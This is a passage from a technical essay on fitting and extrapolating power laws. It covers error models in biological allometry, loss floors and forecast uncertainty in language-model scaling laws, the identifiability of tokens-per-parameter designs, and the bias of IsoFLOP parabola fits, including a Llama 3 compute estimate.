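Comparing likelihoods can also show whether additive or multiplicative error fits the data better. One fits both models and computes the likelihood of each, which is the probability density it assigns to the observed values. For the log-log model, which assumes multiplicative error, each density must be divided by y to convert it to the original units. The Akaike criterion, corrected for small samples, then turns the likelihoods into comparable scores. *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are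 necessary in allometry* (2013), a letter in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, applies this test to metabolic rates in the weasel family. The exponent is 1.49 with additive error and 0.74 with multiplicative error, and the multiplicative model scores better by 22 points. The additive model also makes negative metabolic rates plausible for small animals.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether multiplicative or additive error better described 471 published data sets. They first checked by simulation that the error model matters. Log-log regression estimated the exponent better in 91% of simulated cases with multiplicative error, and nonlinear regression did so in almost all cases with additive error. With the wrong method, a nominal 95% confidence interval sometimes contained the true exponent only 20% of the time. In the real data, multiplicative error fitted better in 68.6% of the sets and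 additive error in 16.6%, while neither was clearly better in the rest.

For the mammals, the multiplicative model scored better by 306 points, which is strong evidence against the estimate of 0.91. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with the 3/4 law. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because both models they compared were pure power laws. If the trend is curved, a straight line is the wrong model, however well the noise is described.

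Packard (2014), in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, made a similar complaint and refitted four of the 471 sets with up to nine models each. In one set, 27 of the 29 observations were at the low end of the size range and two at the high end, with none between. The log-log model beat standard nonlinear regression by 79 points, but no curve described the data well. In another set, the best model was a straight line on the original scale with a non-zero intercept. Packard also pointed out that the test confounds two properties, because the log-log model both assumes a different shape for the error distribution and lets the scatter grow with y. When Packard separated these properties in a third set, a model with normal errors and growing scatter scored best, though its exponent was 0.061, the same as from log-log regression. These examples show that the best model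 in a comparison may still be a poor one, but Packard picked the four sets by hand, so they can't establish how common such problems are.

The opposite mistake can also cause large errors. *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry* (Mascaro, Litton and colleagues, 2011) found that equations fitted with additive error, the default in most software, could bias biomass estimates for young forests by up to 100%.

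As long as one fits the loss itself, the choice matters less for language models than for metabolic rates, which span several orders of magnitude. Over a hundredfold range of model size, the loss may fall only from about 3.6 to 2.2, so the squared weights differ by a factor of less than three.

### The bias on transforming back

A log-log fit predicts the average of log y. Exponentiating that prediction gives A·x^b, which is the median of y if the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale. The mean is higher because an upward error in log y raises y by more than an equal downward error lowers it. For example, an error of log 2 either doubles or halves y, and the average of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25.

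The size of the gap follows from averaging e^ε over the normal distribution. The integrand contains the exponent

ε − ε²/(2σ²)

Completing the square turns this into

−(ε − σ²)²/(2σ²) + σ²/2

The first part is the exponent of another normal distribution, centred on σ², which integrates to 1. What remains is the factor

mean of e^ε = exp(σ²/2)

so the mean of y at a given x is A·x^b·exp(σ²/2). The correction changes the constant in front but leaves the exponent alone.

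For the mammals under 10 kg in the previous section, the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.153 in base-10 logarithms, or 0.352 in natural logarithms. The correction factor is therefore 1.064, so the uncorrected curve underestimates the mean by about 6%. If the errors are not normal, one can instead use the "smearing estimate", the average of e^ε over the observed residuals. Echavarria-Heras, Castro-Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessment of a Takagi–Sugeno-Kang fuzzy model assembly* that this estimate overcorrects in some settings.

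Training runs are so much less noisy that the bias is negligible. With random variation of 1%, σ is 0.01 and the factor is 1.00005, so the bias cannot explain a loss forecast that is off by several per cent.

### Leaving out the floor

A common cause of such misses is the irreducible loss, E. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs gives the following curve for models with unlimited training data:

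L = 1.817 + 482·N^(−0.348)

Suppose a researcher has models with 10 million and 1 billion parameters that lie exactly on this curve, draws a straight line through them on logarithmic axes, and extends it to 100 billion. The table compares the line with the formula. The local slope is the absolute value of the true curve's slope at that size.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Loss above the floor | Local slope | Loss from the straight line |
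|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 3.58 | 1.77 | 0.172 | 3.58 |
| 10⁸ | 2.61 | 0.79 | 0.106 | 2.79 |
| 10⁹ | 2.17 | 0.36 | 0.057 | 2.17 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.98 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 1.69 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.89 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 1.32 |

The straight line has an exponent of −0.109. It drops below 1.817, the lowest loss possible under the formula, at about 5 billion parameters, only five times the size of the largest model in the fit. At 100 billion parameters, the line predicts a loss of 1.32, while the formula predicts 1.89.

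The local slope shows how the error arises. On logarithmic axes, the slope of any curve is (N/L)·dL/dN. For L = E + A·N^(−α), the derivative dL/dN is −α·A·N^(−α−1), so the slope is

−α·A·N^(−α)/L = −α·(L − E)/L

When the loss is far above E, (L − E)/L is close to 1 and the slope is close to −α. As the loss approaches E, the slope approaches zero. In this example, the slope is only half as steep as −0.348 even at the smallest model, because about half of that model's loss is irreducible.

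An exponent fitted without a floor is therefore an average of local slopes over the range of the data, and it is not directly comparable to an exponent for the excess loss. The curve above has an excess-loss exponent of 0.348, but its local slope at about 360 million parameters is 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported. That size is well inside the range they trained. This shows how one curve could produce both numbers, though it does not prove that the floor explains the gap, because the two studies used different text.

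The same problem occurs in biology, where Packard (2023) argues in *What is complex allometry?* that most reported cases of a changing exponent come from omitting the intercept Y₀ from the formula Y = Y₀ + a·X^b. With the intercept included, the slope on logarithmic axes is b·(Y − Y₀)/Y, the same expression as for the loss. Packard's example is the oxygen consumption of 92 Madagascan cockroaches. A quadratic curve fitted to the logarithms scored 10 points better than a straight line on the Akaike criterion, but on the original scale, a power law with a constant exponent and a small intercept also described the data well.

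The example is less conclusive than Packard suggests, because the intercept was not significantly different from zero. An intercept is also a poor explanation for a bend that continues over many orders of magnitude, as the one in mammals seems to, because the slope is within 1% of b once Y is a hundred times as large as Y₀. Omitting an intercept therefore matters mainly at small sizes when the quantity grows with size. Loss falls with size, so omitting its floor matters most at large sizes, where developers want a forecast.

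### Why a high R² does not help

Authors often support a power law by reporting R², the share of the variance in the data that the fitted line accounts for. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the total squared variation around the mean. Any strong trend makes the total variation large, so a straight line can have a high R² even when the true relation is a smooth curve.

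A log-log line fitted to five models spaced evenly between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on the curve above has an R² of 0.975. With five models between 100 million and 1 billion, R² rises to 0.992, but extrapolating that line to 100 billion parameters gives a loss of 1.50, still far below the floor. Packard and Birchard's line for the mammals without the elephant had an R² of 0.985, although its residuals followed an obvious arc.

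The residuals are more informative than R². If the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, the true curve bends upwards. Noise can hide this pattern. In the example that covers a single order of magnitude, every point is within about 0.7% of the line, but changing the random seed shifts a real model's loss by around 1%, so a researcher with one run at each size could not see the bend.

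Including a floor removes most of the error but requires an estimate of E. If the researcher with models at 10⁷ and 10⁹ parameters assumed a floor of 1.7, the fitted exponent would be 0.30 and the forecast at 10¹¹ would be 1.82. A floor of 1.9 would give 0.40 and 1.94. Both forecasts are much closer to 1.89 than the straight line's forecast of 1.32 is, even though the second exponent is a third larger than the first.

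Subtracting the floor also makes the noise uneven on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the loss of every run varies by 0.02. That is 1% of the excess loss at 10 million parameters, but 28% at 100 billion. An ordinary regression of log(L − E) on log N would give these two points equal weight because it assumes their errors have the same variance, which is false here. Fitting the full formula to the loss, as in Approach 3, avoids this problem.

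### Power-law distributions and power-law relations

Much of the criticism of power laws concerns power-law distributions, which describe how often each value of a single variable occurs, with the probability density of x proportional to x^(−k). Altmann describes how Felix Auerbach noticed in 1913 that the population of Germany's r-th largest city was roughly that of Berlin divided by r, which corresponds to a power-law distribution of city sizes. A scaling law for loss is instead a relation between two variables, like the one between the population of US cities and their economic output, which grows roughly as population to the power 1.12.

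*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, 2007; journal version 2009) describes a widely used procedure for fitting power laws to observed distributions. Before that, many researchers had fitted a line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, which gives unreliable exponents because the counts in the tail are small and noisy.

Their procedure begins with the exponent. Since few distributions follow a power law all the way down, it considers only the n values above some threshold x_min. The estimate that makes those values most probable is

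k = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

To choose x_min, one repeats this for every candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the share of values below each x).

The next step tests whether the best power law fits the data well enough. One generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, drawing values below x_min from the real data, and repeats the whole fitting procedure on each, including the choice of x_min. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fitted power law than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and co-authors reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A larger p-value means only that the data are compatible with a power law.

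The last step compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal and exponential distributions. This means checking whether the difference in log-likelihood between two fitted models is large compared with its expected random variation. Often it is not, and the data are not enough to choose between the models.

Apart from the formula for k, these steps have counterparts in fitting a scaling law. The most direct is comparing rival forms. One can fit a pure power law, a power law with a floor and a formula with a break to the same runs, then compare their scores or, better, their predictions for larger runs left out of the fit.

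Choosing x_min corresponds to deciding which small models to leave out. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance cannot guide that decision, because the researcher picks the model sizes and their distribution therefore carries no information. The researcher can instead drop the smallest runs one at a time and check whether the estimates stabilize, although each dropped run leaves less data and a shorter range.

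One can test the fit by simulating many scaling ladders from the fitted formula with realistic noise, refitting each, and checking how often the residuals are as large as the real ones. This requires a separate estimate of the noise from repeated runs with different seeds, because otherwise the errors of a bad fit can be mistaken for noise. Passing the test is weaker evidence here than in many studies of distributions, because a ladder may have only a few dozen runs, while those studies have thousands of values.

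In 2012 Stumpf and Porter argued in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* that a power law needs a mechanism to explain it as well as statistical support, and that most reported power laws lacked both. Physics World's *Pondering the power law* explains that physicists had been so interested in power laws because, if earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow the same one, similar dynamics might drive both. That reasoning had worked well for some phase transitions, such as a heated magnet losing its magnetism.

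Power laws can arise without any special mechanism, which is one reason to be careful. The sum of many independent quantities with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, generally has a power-law tail. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Power Laws* reports this argument. It also quotes Stumpf and Porter's statement that "the overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing, but disputes their reading of the evidence.

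Shalizi argued on the blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012) that predictions of catastrophic solar flares depend on whether the tail of the distribution is a pure power law, which the data support only weakly. Extending a straight line to a much larger language model has the same weakness, because the forecast depends on the curve's shape where there are no observations. A well-tested mechanism could give a reason to expect a particular shape there.

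### Do theories of neural scaling supply the mechanism?

Sharma and Kaplan (2022) offer a geometric explanation in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*. An image or a text consists of many numbers, but the variation that matters may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. Sharma and Kaplan propose that a network divides the manifold into small regions and uses its parameters to approximate the right answer in each.

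Their toy version uses a d-dimensional cube cut into N smaller cubes of side s, with one constant prediction per small cube. Filling the large cube takes N = s^(−d) small ones, so s = N^(−1/d). If the target changes smoothly, the error within a small cube is at most proportional to s, and the squared error to s², or N^(−2/d). A network that fits a sloping plane in each region does better. Its error is proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴, which gives

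loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy behaves like a squared error when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, so the theory predicts α ≈ 4/d for it as well. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls more slowly with added parameters when the dimension d is high.

The prediction is testable because one can estimate d separately from α. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in a trained network's last hidden layer. They tested the theory most thoroughly on artificial tasks, where small networks learned to imitate random "teacher" networks and they could vary d. They also tested it on image classifiers for four standard data sets.

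The test is much looser for language. An exponent α of 0.076 implies a dimension d of about 53, and estimates of such high dimensions are so uncertain that Sharma and Kaplan treat theirs as a lower bound. A lower bound on d gives only an upper bound on α, so many exponents would have passed the test.

In the toy derivation, the error goes to zero as N grows, so the prediction should apply to the excess loss above the floor. If the right exponent for language is 0.348 rather than 0.076, the implied dimension is about 11 instead of 53. Researchers cannot test the theory on language until they agree on which exponent it should explain.

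In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by predicting the exponent from two measurable properties of language. Their theory applies to models limited by the amount of training text.

The first property is how much context helps. Let H_n be the remaining uncertainty about the next token when the previous n tokens are known. The theory assumes that it falls towards a limit as a power law:

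H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. The theory assumes that this correlation is proportional to n^(−κ).

With D training tokens, random sampling noise in a measured correlation is proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation exceeds this noise. Setting n^(−κ) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance:

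n* ∝ D^(1/(2κ))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the uncertainty that remains at n*. Substituting n* into the first power law yields

L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta's team measured both exponents in two text datasets, TinyStories (short stories generated by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each.

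| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the value of context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ, from fading correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for training data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

To compare these predictions with real training curves, they took the lowest loss across models with different context lengths and fitted an exponent to the first few points, then to progressively more. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval overlapped the predicted range even when the fit included all eight points. On TinyStories, it overlapped until the fit included more than ten of the twelve points. They also tested a second prediction, that the loss curves for different context lengths would fall onto a single curve after rescaling by powers of n, and found that the curves largely did.

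This is a considerable achievement for a theory with no parameters fitted to the training curves, but overlapping intervals are a lenient standard. On WikiText, exponents from 0.116 to 0.166 fall within the stated error. With a thousand times more data, the excess loss would drop to 45% of its starting value if the exponent were 0.116 and to 32% if it were 0.166.

The researchers also had to choose between two power laws in WikiText, where correlations follow one up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. They used the first because their models operated in that range. For one type of model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with κ between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the measured interval. A κ of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185, although the overall training curve still matched the original prediction.

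The derivation applies to H_n − H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ by fitting a power law to the losses at short context lengths without subtracting the floor, H_∞. If the floor is well above zero, that γ is a local slope. The floor would also reduce the local slope of the training curve, so theory and experiment could agree over the measured range even if both exponents kept shrinking beyond it. The test therefore supports the proposed link between data and usable context more strongly than it supports extrapolation.

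The range is also short by industrial standards. Even the largest training sets were only big enough for models to use a few tens of tokens of context, while current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory does not address how loss depends on model size.

Several other mechanisms produce power laws. Cagnetta and colleagues cite theories based on skills needed at different frequencies, and on networks that represent many features in few dimensions. They also cite work that found power-law scaling for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no power law. As with the 3/4 exponent in biology, the main evidence for a theory therefore comes from predicting the exponent from separate measurements.

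With a correct theory of the exponent, researchers would still have to estimate E and A, but the task would be much easier. If they knew that α was exactly 0.348, they could recover the whole curve from the models at 10⁷ and 10⁹ parameters in the earlier example. If α were uncertain by 18%, which was the relative error in the WikiText prediction, forecasts from the same two models would range from 1.79 to 1.96, compared with a true value of 1.89.

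## Theory and simulation: errors that arise even when the formula is right

A forecast can be wrong even if its formula is correct. Training runs are noisy, and a badly chosen set of runs can leave some parameters almost undetermined. Some fitting methods also use approximations that give wrong answers even on perfect data. Theory and simulation are well suited to studying these errors because the researcher chooses the true curve and can compare every forecast with it.

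### How the error grows with distance

In the simplest case, the researcher knows the floor, E, and the excess loss follows a power law in compute. For each of n runs, let x be the logarithm of compute and y the logarithm of the excess loss. Assume that the errors in y are independent with the same standard deviation, σ.

A least-squares line always passes through the centre of the data, (x̄, ȳ). The forecast at a new point x* is therefore

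ŷ(x*) = ȳ + b̂·(x* − x̄)

where b̂ is the fitted slope. The average ȳ has variance σ²/n. The slope is a weighted sum of the observations:

b̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)·yᵢ / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Its variance is σ²·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx², which simplifies to σ²/Sxx. The errors in ȳ and b̂ are uncorrelated because the weights in the slope add up to zero, so the two contributions add:

variance of the forecast = σ²·(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

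The first term comes from the height of the line and the second from its slope. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data.

Suppose a line is fitted to five runs at log₁₀ C = 18, 18.5, 19, 19.5 and 20, then used to forecast a run at 22.5, where C is about 316 times that of the largest run. The mean of log₁₀ C is 19, and Sxx is 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5. The forecast is 3.5 units from the mean, so its variance is σ²·(0.2 + 12.25/2.5) = 5.1σ² and its standard error is 2.26σ, about five times the 0.45σ at the mean. A prediction interval also includes the new run's own noise, which raises the forecast's standard error to 2.47σ.

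In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues use a standard result from regression to write the forecast as a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight of run j is

h_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/Sxx

In the example, the weights are −1.2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, from the smallest run to the largest. If the largest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the forecast is 1.6% too high. If the smallest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast is 1.2% too low. The same error in the middle run changes the forecast by only 0.2%. The weights become larger in magnitude as the forecast moves further beyond the largest run. For four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, they are only −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

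The variance formula covers only independent random errors, but the weights also apply to systematic ones. For example, if the smallest models have the worst hyperparameters, their losses are too high and the forecast for a large model will be too optimistic. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not remove this bias.

### What an unknown floor adds

With a known floor, the error in this example is modest. If σ is 2%, the forecast of the excess loss has a standard error of about 4.5%, and the excess loss is small by then. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, illustrate the widening error with a 90% band around a forecast from synthetic runs. The band assumes a fixed floor. But researchers usually have to estimate the floor from the same runs, and Zhao and Ren note that this adds uncertainty tied to the amplitude and slope of the curve.

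To see how much it adds, keep the same five levels of compute and let the true curve be

L = E + 1.3·(C/10¹⁹)^(−0.15)

which is close to the original Chinchilla fit. Suppose that each measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives the standard error of the fitted curve, using the usual linear approximation for nonlinear regression.

| Compute (FLOPs) | True excess loss | Standard error, floor known | Standard error, floor estimated |
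|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.30 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.92 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 10²¹ | 0.65 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 10²²·⁵ | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.126 |

Estimating the floor, E, adds little to the prediction's standard error up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the data end, but makes it more than eight times as large at 10²²·⁵. The estimate of E itself has a standard error of 0.37. Over only two orders of magnitude, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper exponent looks almost the same as one with a lower floor and a shallower exponent, and the two diverge only beyond the data.

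A longer ladder of five runs, spaced evenly from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, would reduce the standard error at 10²²·⁵ FLOPs from 0.126 to 0.048, using about eight times the compute. Repeating the original ladder seven times would reduce the error just as much with slightly less compute, but it would only average out noise. The longer ladder would also make a wrong formula easier to detect.

Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to independent samples of runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart at larger scales, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor varied. These estimates become reliable only when the loss starts to level off, at scales beyond the reach of a small ladder.

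This affects comparisons between designs as well as forecasts. Lourie and colleagues compared "pre-norm" transformers, which normalize the input to each layer, with "post-norm" ones, which normalize after adding the layer's output. Pre-norm did better over the range they tested. When each design was fitted with its own floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead, but when the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The extrapolated ranking therefore depended on an assumption about the floor that could not be tested with these runs. A shared floor is plausible, since both designs are trained on the same text, but fixing the floor at the wrong value would bias the forecast without widening its interval.

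### One ratio of tokens to parameters

Researchers extrapolate to new ratios of tokens to parameters as well as to more compute, for example when they plan to train a small model on extra data. The variance formula suggests that this is risky if all the fitted runs share one ratio, because the runs then have no spread in that direction.

To see what goes wrong, let every run have D = kN for a fixed k. The Chinchilla formula becomes

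L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, if α = β = 0.31 and k = 20, the combined coefficient is 558 both for A = 400 and B = 400 and for A = 200 and B = 906. Both pairs predict the same loss for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so adding more such runs cannot distinguish them. But for a model with a billion parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 0.17. The compute-optimal ratio is 1 token per parameter under the first pair and about 131 under the second.

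Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, so A and B can usually be identified, but only weakly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) measures how weakly, using the condition number. As A and B move away from their best values, the sum of squared residuals rises quickly in one direction and slowly in another, and the condition number is the ratio of the faster rate to the slower one. Its square root is the ratio of the corresponding standard errors, so a condition number of 10,000 means that the worst-determined combination of A and B has a standard error 100 times that of the best-determined one.

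A small increase in A raises the predicted loss in proportion to N^(−α), and a small increase in B raises it in proportion to D^(−β). With D = kN, the second effect divided by the first is

k^(−β)·N^(α−β)

If this quotient were the same for every run, a decrease in B could exactly cancel an increase in A. At a single ratio it varies only through N^(α−β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and with the largest model 15 times the size of the smallest, it changes by just 18%. For small gaps, the variation is roughly proportional to α − β. The slower rate of increase in the squared residuals is proportional to the square of that variation, so

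condition number ∝ 1/(α − β)²

Halving the gap between the exponents quadruples the condition number and doubles the standard errors of A and B.

For the original Chinchilla exponents and 14 model sizes, Kricheli and colleagues calculate a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 when only A and B are free. When E, α and β are also free, they calculate that the confidence interval for A is roughly 10,000 times as wide as that for the combined coefficient. For this gap between the exponents, their theorem guarantees only that the ratio of the two widths is at least 0.16, so the practical warning depends on the calculation.

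None of this affects a forecast at the ratio used in the fit, because the combined coefficient is well determined and a simple curve of loss against model size or compute is enough. The fixed-ratio forecasts that Videau and colleagues attribute to frontier laboratories therefore avoid the problem. The problem arises when someone uses a one-ratio fit to choose the best ratio, or to separate the loss due to model size from the loss due to data.

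### A test for published designs

Training at several ratios makes the quotient vary even when α equals β. Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that researchers can apply before training anything. For K ratios k₁ to k_K, they compute k^(−β) for each and take the variance, V. The design passes if

V ≥ (1 + m)² / κ

where m is the average of k^(−2β) over the ratios and κ is the highest acceptable condition number, usually 100. The only other input is a rough value of β from the literature.

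With β = 0.28 and ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, the two values of k^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance of 0.0151 exceeds the threshold of 0.0123, so the design passes with a score (variance divided by threshold) of 1.22. Ratios of 20 and 100 score 0.48 and fail. Adding ratios between the two extremes lowers the variance, so the spread matters more than the number of ratios.

Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published designs; 11 passed and 13 failed. Three of the designs that failed used a single ratio. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily with a score of 5.55. A ladder from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo project, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, scored 0.47.

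Failing the quick test is a mild warning. Most of the failing designs missed the target by less than a factor of four, which the paper describes as "a weakly determined N-D split, not an unusable fit". The threshold is also an approximation for nearly equal exponents. The design with ratios of 20 and 100 fails the quick test, but its exact condition number at ten of the paper's model sizes was 80, which meets the target.

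The verdict also depends on the choice of units. Counting tokens in batches of 40 instead of singly would raise the same design's score from 0.48 to 1.17, enough to pass, although the runs and their forecasts would be identical. The condition number grows as α approaches β in any units, but the cut-off at 100 depends on the units chosen. A more direct check is to simulate the planned runs with realistic noise and measure how much the forecast of interest varies.

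### What happened with small models

To test how experimental design affects forecasts, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text datasets. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 data sizes in a grid, with ratios from about 0.2 to more than 50. They fitted four formulas to the runs from each design and compared the predictions for runs outside both designs, including runs with larger models.

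The fixed-ratio design fitted its own training data better, but the grid gave better predictions in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. The grid's typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed ratios. The grid predicted better 72.1% of the time for test runs close to the fixed ratios and 98.7% of the time for runs at other ratios.

The 1,500 comparisons come from 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, with each fit repeated from 30 random starting points on the same trained models, so they are not 1,500 independent experiments. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. This is still a clear result, but it does not show how much the outcome would change if the models were retrained.

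The theorem also covers only a single ratio, while the weaker design in this experiment had 12. For designs with several ratios, variance does not explain the results well. Kricheli and colleagues compared many pairs of smaller designs with equal numbers of runs. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the theory predicted lower variance for the grid in only 5% of the pairs where the competing design had more than one ratio. Yet on average the grids won more often than they lost. Kricheli and colleagues attribute the Kaplan formula's poor predictions to bias, meaning that the formula fits imperfectly and its error depends on which runs are used to fit it. Bias may explain some of the other wins too.

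Evidence from other ranges is weaker. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, closer to normal practice, the grid did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. Kricheli and colleagues also drew designs of equal size from ten public releases of training runs, some with models above a billion parameters. At the usual target of 100, the more varied designs did better 50% of the time, and 47% of the time in the five releases where every run had finished training.

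The algebra for a single ratio is sound, and fits that are almost equally good but have very different parameters also occur on published ladders. A researcher who needs A and B separately should therefore train at widely spaced ratios. But the 97.3% figure applies to very small models trained on very little data, so it is not a good estimate of the benefit for a typical ladder.

### Why Approach 2 misses on perfect data

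IsoFLOP runs vary the ratio within every compute budget, so they can avoid this problem, but fitting parabolas to them, as Approach 2 does, introduces another. Czech and colleagues tested the method on noiseless losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula. They used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with 15 model sizes per budget centred on the true optimum.

Approach 2 can give a slightly wrong scaling law even when it is fitted to perfect data from the Chinchilla formula. With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it got the exponent for the optimal number of tokens right but the intercept wrong. It recovered the right answer when α and β were equal.

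The reason is that the valley is lopsided. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, so that w = 0 at the true optimum, and let P be the size penalty A/N^α at that point. The size and data penalties satisfy the balance condition from the compute split, and D falls as N rises. Expanding the loss around the optimum gives

L ≈ L_min + ½·αP·(α + β)·[ w² − (α − β)·w³/3 ]

The first term in the brackets is a parabola. The second term is zero if α = β. If α is larger than β, the second term makes the loss rise faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large.

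A least-squares parabola has no cubic term, so it has to imitate w³ with a straight line. For a grid centred on the optimum, the best such line is m·w, where m = Σw⁴/Σw². The bottom of the fitted parabola then moves from 0 to

w = (α − β)·m/6

Because m grows with the square of the grid's logarithmic width, wide grids do much worse than narrow ones. With the original exponents, the formula gives a shift of 0.3% for a grid from half to twice the optimal size. A grid from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimal size is four times as wide in logarithms, so the shift is 16 times as large, or about 5%.

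These figures match the simulations. Czech and colleagues report an intercept error of 0.3% for the ±2× grid and 4.1% for the ±16× grid. The intercept is a logarithm, and the 4.1% error corresponds to a forecast with 5.1% too few tokens. For a much more lopsided surface, with α three times β, the forecasts had 1.7% too few tokens for the ±2× grid and 23% too few for the ±16× grid.

The shift is the same at every budget, so it raises or lowers the line of log N against log C without changing its slope. Unlike the effect of random error in the slope, it does not grow with the extrapolation factor.

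For text models, the cost is tiny. Near the optimum, the fraction of compute wasted by choosing the wrong size is about

½·(α + β)·w²

because the valley is flat at the bottom. With the original exponents, a 5% error wastes less than 0.1% of the compute. An error of 60% would waste about 7%.

### Grids in the wrong place

Researchers don't know the optimum before running the experiment, so they have to centre each grid on a guess. Czech and colleagues simulated this with α = β, so that the lopsided shape had no effect. When they centred every grid on three times the optimal number of tokens, Approach 2 overestimated the optimum. The fitted minimum moves towards the centre of the grid because a parabola fitted to one side of the valley locates the bottom poorly. For a very narrow grid, the error is about 4%.

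Widening the grid reduces this error because more runs lie near the true minimum or on its other side. But it increases the error from a lopsided valley, so no single width minimizes both errors.

A wrong guess at the optimum does more harm if it gets worse with scale. In another simulation, the grid was centred correctly at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the optimum at the largest. Because the resulting error differed between budgets, it tilted the fitted line and gave the wrong exponent, which makes forecasts less accurate the further they extrapolate. On the most asymmetric surface, drift and asymmetry together made the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs wrong by up to 35%, even though the data contained no noise.

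Researchers often centre their grids using an earlier scaling law. Because estimates are pulled towards the centre of the grid, the new estimate then looks more like the old one than it should. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre grids and drift in published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, but judge this from the graphs without measuring it.

### The Llama 3 estimate

To quantify these errors, Czech and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. They recovered the IsoFLOP runs from a published graph and applied both Approach 2 and Approach 3. Their Approach 2 fit gave a token exponent of 0.537, the same as Meta's.

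At the full budget, Approach 2 gave a token count about 60% higher than Approach 3 did, and therefore a smaller model. Based on the Approach 3 surface, a better split between model size and tokens could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute. That saving is worth an estimated $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million, assuming the chips run at 50% of peak speed and cost $2 an hour each.

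This estimate assumes that the Approach 3 fit is correct. Both methods extrapolate from the same small runs, and nobody trained a second model at full scale to see which was right. The calculation also assumes that the Chinchilla formula still holds at that scale.

The parabola itself probably causes little of the 6.5%. When Czech and colleagues generated perfect data from their fitted Llama 3 surface, with a narrow grid that drifted to three times the optimum, Approach 2 wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The two exponents are almost equal on that surface, so asymmetry causes little error.

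The rest must come from features of the real runs that the simulation left out. Czech and colleagues removed the points far to one side of each minimum and dropped every budget whose losses did not clearly curve upwards. Approach 2 then gave nearly the same answer as Approach 3 had given on the unfiltered data. The 6.5% is therefore stronger evidence that Approach 2 is sensitive to badly placed or uninformative runs than it is evidence that parabolas are inaccurate.

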